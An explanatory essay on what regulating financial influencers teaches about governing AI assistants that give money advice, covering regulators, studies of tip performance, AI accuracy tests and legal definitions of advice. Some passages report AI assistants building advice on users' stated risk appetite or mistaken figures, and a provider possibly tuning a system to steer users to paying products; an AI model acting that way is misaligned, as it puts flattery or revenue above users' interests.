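# Lessons from regulating finfluencers for governing AI assistants that give advice

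## Finfluencers, AI assistants and the regulators involved

A finfluencer is a person who publishes investment or money tips to followers on social media, usually without a financial licence. An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system that answers questions about pensions, shares and debt, among other subjects. Its AI provider is the company that offers it to the public, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini.

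Finfluencers and AI assistants both give money tips to people who mostly do not pay a licensed adviser. Regulators dealt with finfluencers first. Authorities in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have tried requiring them to register, putting duties on the firms that pay them, demanding disclosure, pressing the platforms that carry their posts and taking some offenders to court. That experience is the nearest precedent for governing AI assistants that talk about money, and parts of it may transfer well. But authorities designed these rules for a person with an audience, a sponsor and perhaps a YouTube channel, and an AI assistant has none of those in quite the same form.

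### What finfluencers do and how they earn

IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators, describes finfluencers as individuals who use social media to share investment content, from general financial education to tips on particular shares. Share tips seem to be the most common content. Some finfluencers deal in riskier products, such as crypto assets or contracts for difference, which are bets on a price, often with borrowed money. Finfluencers post long explanatory videos on YouTube, short tips on TikTok and Instagram, and trading signals in Telegram groups. A few are licensed professionals, others are unlicensed people hired by financial firms, and the rest work for themselves.

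National definitions of a finfluencer vary. French law covers only people who promote something for payment. The Dutch regulator includes any natural person who makes statements about investing online, regardless of audience size, so an unpaid enthusiast with two hundred followers meets the Dutch definition but not the French one. Both definitions describe someone addressing the public, which an AI assistant does not do in a private conversation.

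Finfluencers earn income from several sources, often at once. Platforms share advertising revenue with people who draw traffic. In *Unregulated Financial Influencers*, a report for the US advocacy group Better Markets, Schiffrin (2024) points out that traffic flows to posts that promise quick solutions or guaranteed money, while a finfluencer who posts nuanced, realistic advice struggles to earn back the costs.

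Sponsors pay more directly. A broker may offer a flat fee for each post or video, a one-off sum that depends on clicks, or a yearly amount for an agreed number of articles and reviews. The US securities regulator sued Kim Kardashian for not disclosing that she was paid to promote a crypto token, EthereumMax, in an Instagram story. Around 60% of the regulators that IOSCO surveyed had seen contracts between finfluencers and financial firms in their own countries, and some reported single firms working with 40 to 60 influencers.

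The same regulators say that referral commission is by far the most widespread arrangement. The broker gives the finfluencer a personal link or code and pays for each follower who opens an account with it. Some contracts pay only once the follower has deposited a set amount or made a set number of trades. The finfluencer then has a reason to want the follower to trade, whether or not trading is good for the follower.

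Many finfluencers also sell their followers courses, coaching, newsletters, trading signals and access to paid chat groups. *Clicks and Credibility 2.0* (2026), a study of 48 finfluencers in India by CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, found that many also run advisory, tax or legal businesses that may benefit from their online following. Some hold seminars or run private groups where regulators cannot see what they recommend.

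Some finfluencers also profit from their followers' own buying. In a pump-and-dump scheme, people who already hold a large amount of an asset promote it to raise its price, often with false claims, and sell once their followers have bought. Scalping is a smaller version in which someone buys an asset, recommends it, and sells as the price rises. The US regulator has alleged that a group of day traders with large social media followings ran a pump-and-dump in penny stocks, which are shares priced below $5. One member pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2023.

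### What an AI assistant does with a money question

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) includes two sample answers to a request for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT gave general advice to set a target, cut back on takeaways and unused subscriptions, and move money into savings on payday. With the accounts connected, it used the user's own figures. It put spending on dining and drinks at about $1,620 between 1 February and 9 May, and proposed a cap of $450 a month, with similar limits for shopping and transport. It estimated savings of roughly $705 a month and recommended moving $500 of that automatically.

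No finfluencer can do that for a hundred thousand followers. The connected version is closer to a first meeting with a human adviser, although the sample concerns household spending and does not recommend an investment. OpenAI opened the feature to its top tier of US subscribers in May 2026 and to the cheaper Plus tier in June. It works with more than 12,000 financial institutions and covers balances, transactions, investments and debts. ChatGPT can read this data but cannot move money or see full account numbers. It can store the goals and obligations users mention and use them in later conversations. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT, and it tells them that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

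Subscriptions are the simplest part of the provider's income, though only a minority of users pay for one. They give the provider an incentive to keep its customers, but no obvious reason to favor one fund over another.

Advertising is newer and could change that. OpenAI began its first test in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go tiers see ads, while people on Plus and higher tiers don't. OpenAI's help pages state that ads are labeled and run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers. OpenAI is the only source for that separation, and it has already changed its ad rules. When the test began, OpenAI turned away all financial-services advertisers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Search Engine Journal reported that in April OpenAI stopped blocking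 ads by default in conversations about financial advice, and that by August it was approving finance advertisers one at a time through manual review. OpenAI still keeps ads out of conversations it treats as sensitive, and its *Ad policies* count serious financial hardship as a personal vulnerability. Anthropic keeps advertising out of conversations with Claude, according to AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, so OpenAI's practices don't represent AI providers in general.

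Referrals from AI assistants are mostly still at the planning stage. OpenAI wants users to be able to get a credit card recommendation, see their estimated approval odds and submit an application, all inside ChatGPT and with partners such as the financial software company Intuit. It announced no commission for this, but a finfluencer who made the same referral would normally collect one. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the UK's financial regulator, expects AI providers to add referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing to their business models. Users may mistake the resulting recommendations for neutral help.

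### The regulators

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's capital markets, has gone further than most regulators against finfluencers. It has a registration requirement, heavy penalties, and rules on how licensed firms may use finfluencers. Even so, only 6% of the finfluencers in CFA Institute's sample were registered with SEBI.

In the United States, the main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The SEC is the federal agency that enforces securities law, including the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the main federal statute on investment advice. Schiffrin argues that it is unclear how far the act, written when advice came from offices and newsletters, covers people on TikTok. FINRA is a private body that polices brokers under the SEC's oversight. It has authority over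 brokers but not the people they hire, so its guidance defines a social media influencer as any third party that a firm contracts with or pays for social media communications.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms in the UK. Its licences, called authorisations, cover activities, so any business needs permission to carry on a regulated activity, whether it is a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist. The perimeter separates activities that need a licence from those that do not. In the FCA's view, general-purpose AI assistants are currently outside it, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Mills recommended reviewing that position within three to six months. In an October 2026 speech,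 *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer asked AI providers only for clearer disclaimers (Rusu, 2026). That week, the FCA's head of consumer investments told the trade press that the regulator will not press for new legislation on AI either, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

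In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates and issues guidance, while most of the supervising is done by national authorities, including the AMF in France, the AFM in the Netherlands, Consob in Italy, the CNMV in Spain and the FSMA in Belgium. In February 2024 ESMA warned people who post investment recommendations on social media that EU market abuse rules apply to them. National authorities use quite different methods. Spain's CNMV sampled finfluencers' posts and contacted those who most clearly seemed to be issuing recommendations. Belgium's FSMA built a tool that scrapes social networks for crypto advertisements, which its staff then check by hand.

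These regulators meet in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards but cannot bind its members. Its final report on finfluencers, from May 2025, is based on a survey of those members. Of 34 regulators, 30 agreed that finfluencers can put investors at risk. The most common worry, raised by 14 of them, was unsuitable advice from people without a licence. Most also thought that finfluencers could do some good, above all by explaining investing to young people who read little else about it.

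The regulators surveyed did not agree on whether existing law is enough. Most countries had written no code specifically for finfluencers and relied on their existing rules for advice, advertising and market manipulation. Some regulators found this easy, while others pointed to gaps: firms operating from abroad, platforms slow to block illegal content, business relationships that leave no contract or payment to find, and "educational" material that amounts to general advice. IOSCO responded with good practices that members "could consider". Regulators might define which finfluencer activities fall under their authority, adapt their frameworks where gaps exist, call for standardised disclaimers and clear statements of who is paying, monitor social media with better tools, and educate both investors and finfluencers. Licensed firms that use finfluencers should have compliance measures to manage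 the conflicts of interest. The discussion of celebrity endorsements mentions generative AI as a means of faking them, which is a different problem from an AI system that gives the advice itself.

### Five features that the rules depend on

The rules on finfluencers differ by country, but most of them rely on at least one of five facts about finfluencers. If a fact that a rule relies on isn't true of an AI assistant, the rule will fail unless something else can serve the same purpose.

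| Feature | Finfluencer | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A nameable speaker within reach | Usually, unless anonymous or abroad | The system has no legal personality; its provider is easy to name |
| One message that everybody can see | Yes for public posts, no for closed groups | No |
| A payment from someone with an interest | Often | Not for the answer itself, on present evidence |
| A separate host that can remove the message | Yes | No |
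| Provable intent | Sometimes | Not in the system; possibly in the provider's records |

Licences, fines and court orders have to apply to an identifiable person or company. Finfluencers mostly trade on their own names and faces, although about a tenth of CFA Institute's Indian sample worked from outside India. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, for the point that AI systems cannot be sued or prosecuted. Their providers can be, and a regulator can find a handful of large companies far more easily than thousands of finfluencers. When a bank's app runs inside ChatGPT, however, the customer may not be able to tell which company is responsible for what.

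Public posts let a regulator see what the customer saw. FINRA could review more than a thousand social media communications for one exercise, and the Belgian scraping tool also relies on posts being public. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each user in private, so two people who ask the same question may read different things, and regulators have no public answers to sample. Providers keep conversation histories, so a record often exists, but an outsider can read it only if the user or the provider hands it over. Regulators already face a milder form of this problem with finfluencers' closed Telegram groups.

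These rules use payment to identify where the bias lies, so that a law can require its disclosure, and to trace a firm that usually holds a licence and has something to lose. A finfluencer who takes a broker's money has a sponsor whom the regulator can call in, whereas an AI assistant that names a broker's product may have no commercial link to that broker. In that case, the answer can still be wrong or lopsided, but the regulator has no sponsor to pursue. If AI providers start taking commission, the rules that depend on payment become usable again.

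When a finfluencer ignores a regulator, the regulator can ask a platform such as YouTube, which hosts the video but did not make it, to take it down. An AI provider both generates and delivers its answers, so there is no separate intermediary to notify, and the user has already read the answer by the time anyone objects. However, the provider can quickly change how its system answers all users, and no platform has that control over what a finfluencer says.

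Intent separates fraud from a bad tip. Prosecutors can show that a finfluencer bought a share on Monday, praised it on Tuesday and sold it on Wednesday. An ordinary AI assistant holds no shares and gains nothing when the user buys, so its conduct has no equivalent pattern. A provider's staff could still act with intent, for instance by tuning the system to steer users towards products that pay the company. Mills raises a similar possibility, in which an interface looks neutral while the system behind it is optimised for engagement, conversion or revenue. Proof of intent would then have to come from the company's internal documents and contracts, which a regulator can obtain only if it has the power to demand them.

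## What goes wrong with each kind of advice

A rule that works on finfluencers is only worth copying for AI assistants if they cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Researchers who measure followers' losses mostly find that the cause is bad tips, though hidden sponsors and pump-and-dump schemes are the harms that make the news.

### How finfluencers' tips perform

The largest study, *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024), analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 accounts on StockTwits, a social network where people post short comments about particular shares. The posts date from July 2013 to January 2017, according to LeCompte's *Stocktwits Tweeters as Investing Experts*.

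Bloomberg, the financial data company, rated each post as positive, neutral or negative about the share. The researchers then calculated the share's abnormal return, which is its return over the next 20 trading days (about a month) minus the return that its exposure to common risk factors would predict. A positive post before a 2% abnormal rise counts as plus 2, and so does a negative post before a 2% abnormal fall. An account's score is the average across all its positive and negative posts.

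The average account scored −0.67% a month, but the standard error on an account's score averaged 4.35 percentage points, so a good record could easily be luck. The researchers therefore assumed that accounts come in three types. Skilled accounts have a true abnormal return above zero, unskilled accounts have a return of exactly zero, and "antiskilled" accounts have a return below zero. They added random luck to each type and estimated which mix would best reproduce the scores in the data.

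In the best-fitting model, 28% of accounts were skilled, 17% unskilled and 55% antiskilled. The 2023 version by Kakhbod and colleagues had almost the same proportions. Following the skilled accounts would have earned up to 2.6% a month in abnormal returns, and following the antiskilled ones would have lost 2.3% a month. The antiskilled accounts did worse than picking shares at random, which would have earned abnormal returns of about zero. Most of them lost only about 1.2% a month, but about 9% of all accounts were in a group that lost around 9% a month.

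Skilled accounts had fewer followers than the other two types when the researchers collected follower counts in February 2018, a year after the last posts. Posting volume and positivity seem to be part of the reason. An account with ten times as many posts was about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled, and accounts with a larger share of positive posts were more likely to be antiskilled. Antiskilled accounts tended to praise shares that had just gone up, while skilled ones were more neutral and more willing to bet against recent price moves. Kakhbod and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which social media spreads whatever engages people, whether or not it is good. They also suggest that people like to follow others who invest the way they do.

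Half the accounts had ten followers or fewer, so many of these "finfluencers" are hobbyists whom no broker would sponsor. StockTwits lets anyone post, whereas Seeking Alpha vets its contributors. An earlier study that Kakhbod and colleagues cite classed 56% of Seeking Alpha authors as skilled, and another classed about 94% of professional analysts as skilled. The studies used different statistical models, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the ordering suggests that vetting helps.

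Two later studies looked at YouTube, where the audiences are much larger. In *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label each recommendation in 288 videos from 22 channels, posted between 2018 and 2024. Buying every recommended share and holding it for six months returned 9.7% a year, against 11.3% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Doing the opposite of the advice returned 17.9%, but its return for the risk taken was worse than the index fund's. The researchers started from a published list of the best value-investing channels, which may have made finfluencers look better than they are.

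The annotators also scored how much conviction each speaker conveyed through tone, facial expression and delivery. High-conviction picks did much better than hesitant ones, yet putting more money into the high-conviction picks cut the overall return to 4.5% a year. A viewer who trusted the most confident speakers would still have trailed an index fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100.

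Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen studied a much larger sample, 231 channels and about 46,000 videos from 2016 to 2022, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?*. They assumed that a viewer bought each recommended asset the day after the video and held it for a year. The median portfolio finished 43 percentage points behind the S&P 500, a far larger gap than in *VideoConviction*. Papies and Jacobsen included crypto assets and commodities, used a longer holding period and reported the median channel. Any of these choices could contribute to the difference, so I would not quote a single figure for what following finfluencers costs.

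The studies agree more on the mechanism, which appears to be that finfluencers notice a share once it is already popular and their followers buy late. In Papies and Jacobsen's data, recommended assets had typically beaten the market before the video and lagged it afterwards. Vaibhav Lalwani's study of 38 Indian YouTube channels, which Verdickt summarises, found a systematic preference for heavily traded, expensive shares with strong recent gains.

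The studies disagree about whether a careful follower could identify skilled finfluencers. Kakhbod and colleagues think posting habits give partial clues to skill. Papies and Jacobsen tested subscriber numbers, views, verified status and other visible traits, and found that only a focus on crypto predicted higher returns, which came with severe swings. Even if posting habits do help, a careful follower would have few skilled accounts to find, because fewer than 3% of the StockTwits accounts were unambiguously skilled.

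### Wrong answers from AI assistants

AI assistants answer many money questions correctly. Experts told the US broadcaster NPR that AI can handle the fundamentals of personal finance but may struggle with nuance (Bisaha, 2026, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*). Tests that grade AI assistants' answers find much the same.

In September 2026 Saturn, a UK financial technology firm, published a test of 18 AI models on 121 financial questions. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that about 57% of the answers were incorrect or incomplete, rising to 88% on complex questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have triggered a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate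 financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) carried a warning that errors could cost users "tens of thousands of pounds".

The 57% failure rate counts incomplete answers as well as false ones, so headlines like *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) make things sound a little worse than they are. Saturn is also a company in the business, and it marked the answers itself. The rate is an average over 18 models of very different strength. Haiku 4.5, for example, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and was nearly a year old by then. The best model presumably did better, though people who use free versions don't always get the best model.

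An older test shows how a single score can hide the errors that matter. In September 2025 the UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. According to TechRound, Perplexity scored 71, the AI summaries in Google's search results 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

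Which? put a deliberate error in one question, asking the tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the yearly limit was £20,000. ChatGPT, the most popular tool, and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected the figure, although Meta AI had the worst overall mark.

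Providers have since replaced the models behind all six tools, so these scores are out of date, and a current model may well spot the £25,000 trap. But Saturn found the same gap in performance between simple and complex questions a year later, using different models and questions.

Picking shares is harder than explaining tax rules, and it is a task on which AI assistants can be compared directly with finfluencers. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested AI stock picks in live markets. With the simple conversational prompts an ordinary user would type, the picks were only slightly more accurate than chance and did not consistently beat the market. The models repeatedly made mistakes in finding data, interpreting it and doing the arithmetic. Results improved materially when people gave the models an explicit analytical structure and checked the output repeatedly. Company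 filings also helped.

Results close to chance are poor for an adviser, but they are better than those of most finfluencer accounts on StockTwits, which were reliably wrong. The comparison is loose because the periods and measures differ. An AI assistant also has no audience to keep excited, so it may be less prone to promoting whatever has just gone up. But a retail investor can't easily spot a subtly wrong number in a fluent answer.

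### Advice that hangs on one answer

A portfolio that doesn't suit the client is harder to notice than a wrong fact, which is easy to check. A human adviser is supposed to consider a client's age, income, time horizon, need for ready cash and attitude to risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested whether leading AI models do the same, and found that their recommended allocations depended mostly on the client's self-reported risk tolerance and very little on the other facts. A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old who both describe themselves as adventurous could get much the same portfolio.

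Rumpf and colleagues found in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) that a client's stated appetite for risk moves an AI model's advice roughly three times as much as it moves a human adviser's. This is the closest the evidence comes to flattery, since the assistant bases its recommendation on the sort of investor users think they are. The ISA question is a similar case because two assistants built their answer on the user's mistake, although they may simply not have known the right limit. Comparing portfolios can't show whether assistants flatter users in the stricter sense of dropping sound advice because the user dislikes it.

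Relying so heavily on one answer also makes the advice unstable. People answer questions about risk inconsistently, and may give a different answer next week because of their mood, the wording or something they read that morning. *Same Person, Different Advice* used 77,014 AI replies to measure how much the advice changes when only that answer changes. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what the right advice would be, because a person whose finances and underlying preferences are the same as last week should not get a very different recommendation. The method assumes that when a model is told that an answer is very reliable, its response shows how it treats the person's real attitude. It also can't show whether the advice was good.

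Neither problem shows up in a single conversation, because each answer can look reasonable. The fault appears only when someone compares the answers given to many clients, or to the same client twice. *One Size Fits None* concludes that standard spot checks cannot detect it. A regulator who asks a provider for a few hundred chat logs would probably miss it as well. But anyone can test an AI assistant with thousands of invented clients, which is impossible with a finfluencer. The code and replies from *Same Person, Different Advice* are public so that regulators and companies can run the same audit on other systems.

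Another risk is that everybody gets the same tip. A popular finfluencer can send thousands of people into one small share on the same afternoon. *One Size Fits None* found that web search made the portfolios that AI assistants recommended more alike across clients, but also better diversified. This similarity seems fairly harmless to me as long as the assistants recommend a broad spread of investments. It would matter a lot more if they converged on a few fashionable companies. Mills warns that shared reliance on similar models could cause herding across the financial system.

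### What users believe protects them

Bad advice does more damage when people think someone has checked it, or that someone will compensate them if it goes wrong. The FCA has two surveys from 2026 on this.

The smaller survey covered 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. The scheme pays customers when a financial firm fails, and the ombudsman settles disputes between customers and firms. Neither covers tips from a general-purpose AI assistant.

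Among the same respondents, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources. Yet 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output. If the last two figures cover the whole sample, nearly a quarter of respondents must have held both views.

The larger survey, by the consultancy Yonder, reached 5,026 people with a bank account in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* describes the scenario, in which someone asks a general-purpose AI tool about investment options and something goes wrong. Respondents said what they thought they could do about it, and the correct answer was that they had no formal route.

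| Group | Correctly saw no formal recourse | Chose a protection that does not apply | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers (5,026) | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| People who have used AI (3,473) | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who use AI for personal finance (900) | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The last row is the most worrying because people who use AI for help with their money are twice as likely as consumers in general to believe in a protection that doesn't exist. They are more confident, but no more likely to be right. Using the tools may create false confidence, or people who already feel protected may be more likely to start using them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

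People sometimes act more cautiously than their beliefs about AI would suggest. Among those who used AI when shopping for investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other sources, and only 18% said they followed its suggestion. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how often people check. The survey also found a less careful group, about a fifth of consumers, who use AI regularly and trust it to admit what it doesn't know or to avoid misleading them. In that group, 39% thought they had a way to complain, compared with 18% of more sceptical regular users.

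Finfluencers create a different kind of false comfort. Their followers take popularity and confidence as signs of skill, but the studies of returns suggest that both are poor guides. In the FCA's younger sample, though, only 29% trusted social media influencers, compared with 47% for television and radio and 56% for AI tools. So AI assistants start with far more trust than finfluencers, and a large minority of users also wrongly believe that the assistants have legal backing. I think false reassurance is a bigger problem with AI assistants than with finfluencers.

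### Advice for people who have no adviser

Despite these problems, whether people would be better off without AI assistants depends on what they would do otherwise, and for most people the alternative isn't a professional. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, who also points to £300bn held in low-interest accounts. About 7 million UK adults have £10,000 or more in cash savings and could be missing out on the benefits of investing, according to the FCA's *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments and pensions*. Nearly one in five investors turn to social media for help with decisions. Someone who switches from a finfluencer to an AI assistant may well be better off.

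AI assistants can also help people who avoid advisers for reasons other than cost. In the FCA's larger survey, 31% of AI users agreed that more AI in everyday money management would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person. About a third said it would make financial advice more accessible. The consumer group Which? has published some of the harshest tests of AI tools, but it accepts that they could make searching easier and match people to better products if companies design them to benefit consumers.

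People are turning to AI assistants most readily where the assistants are probably least reliable, and where no affordable human adviser is available. About a third of people who shopped for a pension or an investment in the past year used AI to help, as did nearly half of the small group who sought debt advice. Demand for expert guidance is lower for simpler products such as pet insurance. The FCA suggests that AI appeals to people dealing with pensions, investments and debt because they can ask questions and get tailored explanations on demand. But pensions and debt are full of special cases, and models failed on 88% of complex questions in Saturn's test.

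A rule that made AI assistants refuse money questions would prevent their errors but also take away their help. It would push some people back to finfluencers, whose tips look worse on the evidence above. An average error rate isn't enough to judge this trade-off, because a missing detail in a budget costs little, while a wrong answer about a pension withdrawal can cost thousands.

### Paid bias and fraud

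Finfluencers and AI assistants both make errors and give false reassurance. Paid bias and fraud are, at least for now, mainly problems with finfluencers, who may earn referral commission or run pump-and-dump schemes. The studies of returns can't show how much of the damage comes from paid bias and fraud. Kakhbod and colleagues list conflicts of interest, overconfidence and chasing past gains as possible causes of antiskill, but their data don't record payments. Chasing popular shares would produce much the same losses without any payment, so banning every sponsorship deal would probably leave many bad tips in place.

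In the FCA's larger survey, 63% of consumers were highly concerned that more AI in financial services would mean recommendations that benefit companies rather than them. There is little evidence so far that payments shape what AI assistants recommend, but there is some evidence that the answers can favour companies anyway. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that when Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity offered links to firms that charge for the service alongside the free government one. This can happen without anyone paying for the links, because a firm with a well-made website is easy to find. The user loses the same fee either way, but a rule that requires disclosure of payments would not cover cases where no payment was made.

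Fraud could still reach users through an AI assistant that finds a fraudster's post in a web search and repeats it. Galarnyk and colleagues found that AI models often misread general market commentary in finfluencers' videos as a firm recommendation to buy or sell, though their models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones are likely to do better. When an assistant repeats a fraudulent post, the person who wrote the post intended to deceive, while the AI provider made an error in passing it on.

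## Where the law draws the line between information and advice

Anyone may explain what a share is or report that one fell 4% yesterday, but a business needs a licence to advise people what to do. India, the US, the UK and the EU each define advice differently, and all four definitions predate ChatGPT.

Suppose an unlicensed finfluencer posts a video telling everyone to buy shares in Tarn Foods, a fictional listed company. A 34-year-old with £20,000 in savings asks an AI assistant whether to buy the same shares. The assistant replies that Tarn Foods would suit someone of that age with those savings, and suggests starting with £5,000.

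Most of these definitions apply only if the tip concerns a security or something like one, as a tip to buy Tarn Foods shares clearly does. In the example OpenAI published, ChatGPT proposed a cap on restaurant spending and a monthly transfer into savings. That advice was highly personal but involved no investment.

### The United States and Lowe v. SEC

Under the Investment Advisers Act, an investment adviser is anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The advice can go to a client directly or through publications, and the definition does not require it to be personal.

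SEC staff read those elements broadly in a 1987 release. Compensation means any economic benefit, and it can come from someone other than the person who receives the advice. People are in the business if they hold themselves out as giving investment advice, charge for it in a clearly definable way, or give specific advice more than rarely. On that reading, the Tarn Foods video probably makes the finfluencer an adviser as soon as a broker pays for it, and perhaps once YouTube shares its advertising revenue.

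Finfluencers can be exempt from the Investment Advisers Act if they qualify for its publisher exclusion, which covers the publisher of any bona fide newspaper, news magazine, or business or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court decided who can use that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration and barred Lowe from working with any other adviser. Lowe had several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, which mixed market commentary with recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular shares, and the SEC sued. The trial court allowed the newsletters but stopped Lowe from advising subscribers by telephone, individual letter or in person. An appeals court sided with the SEC on the newsletters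 too, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, concluded that Congress had aimed the act at people who give personalised advice attuned to a client's concerns. Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same text. As long as Lowe's dealings with subscribers stayed impersonal, the newsletters presumably fell within the exclusion, whatever Lowe had done before. The SEC had produced no evidence that Lowe was using them to promote shares Lowe held. In *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, Caspi, Felber and Gillis list the criteria from the case: the advice must be impersonal; the publication must be bona fide, with disinterested commentary and not promotion; and it must circulate generally and regularly, rather than appear in response to particular market events.

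The exclusion is so broad because of free speech concerns. Requiring a licence before publishing is close to the censorship that the First Amendment was meant to prevent, and Stevens noted that Congress in 1940 knew of recent rulings that protected the press. Reading the act narrowly let the majority avoid the constitutional question. Justice White and two others thought that Lowe was an adviser under the act but that the Constitution protected his newsletters anyway. In White's view, someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's circumstances is practising a profession, which a state can license, while someone who addresses people without knowing anything about them is simply speaking. The majority's reading of the act still stands, but White's distinction has been less secure since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court declined to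 treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection.

The Tarn Foods video is as impersonal as Lowe's newsletters, so an unpaid enthusiast who posts every week looks safe. A finfluencer who earns a referral commission from a broker is much more exposed, because a video made to bring in commission is hard to call disinterested. Private groups are riskier still. Yun Soo Oh Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, sold stock picks to members through email and a chat room. He relied on *Lowe* when the SEC sued him, but in 2000 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case.

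The video's strongest point under the test is that it is not tailored to any one viewer. The assistant's reply fails on that point because it takes account of the user's age and savings and is written for one reader. A provider could say that the assistant is a publication of general circulation because anybody can open it, but anybody can also walk into an adviser's office. The provider would have to argue that it falls outside the basic definition of an adviser, either because it is not in the business of advising or because nobody pays it to advise.

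Caspi and colleagues argue that there is a more basic obstacle. General-purpose tools often come from companies that are not dedicated to financial advice, which they say leaves no clearly identifiable person or company to hold liable. That seems too pessimistic, because the act applies to companies as well as people, and it is clear who runs ChatGPT. It is harder to determine whether running ChatGPT counts as being in the business of advising.

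### India

SEBI's 2013 regulations on investment advisers have the same basic structure as the US act. They define investment advice as advice about buying, selling or otherwise dealing in securities or investment products, given by any means of communication for the client's benefit. The definition also includes financial planning, so a detailed savings plan built on someone's accounts could come closer to counting as investment advice in India than elsewhere. An investment adviser is anyone who gives such advice as a business for consideration, or who claims to be an adviser under any name. Consideration covers any economic benefit, including non-cash benefits.

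The regulations exempt advice given through newspapers, magazines, or any electronic, broadcasting or telecommunications medium that is widely available to the public. Unlike the American exemption, this one doesn't require the advice to be disinterested or appear regularly. It covers an open YouTube video about Tarn Foods even if a broker paid for the video. Advice in a paid Telegram group isn't exempt, because it isn't widely available.

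A finfluencer in India can still fall under SEBI's separate 2014 regulations on research analysts, which cover people who make "buy", "sell" or "hold" recommendations or set price targets for listed shares, even if the recommendations aren't personal. A finfluencer who gives only general views on the market falls outside both sets of rules, but one who names Tarn Foods may need to register as a research analyst. SEBI has also reached finfluencers through trading courses that turned out to contain tips.

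The exemption surely requires the advice itself to be widely available to the public, and only the 34-year-old sees the reply about Tarn Foods. An AI provider could argue that the exemption literally covers ChatGPT because it is an electronic medium widely available to the public. But the same is true of the telephone, so on that reading any adviser who worked by phone would not have to register.

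### The European Union

Under MiFID II, the 2014 EU directive that governs investment firms, investment advice means giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked for them. A companion regulation says a personal recommendation must be made to someone as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent, and must recommend a specific step, such as buying or holding a particular instrument. It must also be either presented as suitable for that person or based on their circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

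The finfluencer's video is not investment advice in the EU because it goes to the public and addresses no one in particular. The market abuse rules that ESMA warned finfluencers about still apply to it, but they govern how someone makes a public recommendation and do not require a licence to make one.

The assistant's reply satisfies every element of the definition. It goes to a potential investor, recommends buying a particular share, calls it suitable and mentions the user's age and savings. A provider might hope to avoid this result by having the assistant word its replies more carefully. The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, part of its Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), is the best guide to how much that would help. The UK took over the EU definition, and the FCA's guidance draws on questions and answers published by ESMA's predecessor.

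In the FCA's view, a firm can imply that a product is suitable without using the word. If it shows a customer several products and adds that "people like you tend to buy this product", that can be enough to count as advice, whether or not the product is actually suitable. A person's circumstances include facts such as income and marital status, and preferences such as appetite for risk.

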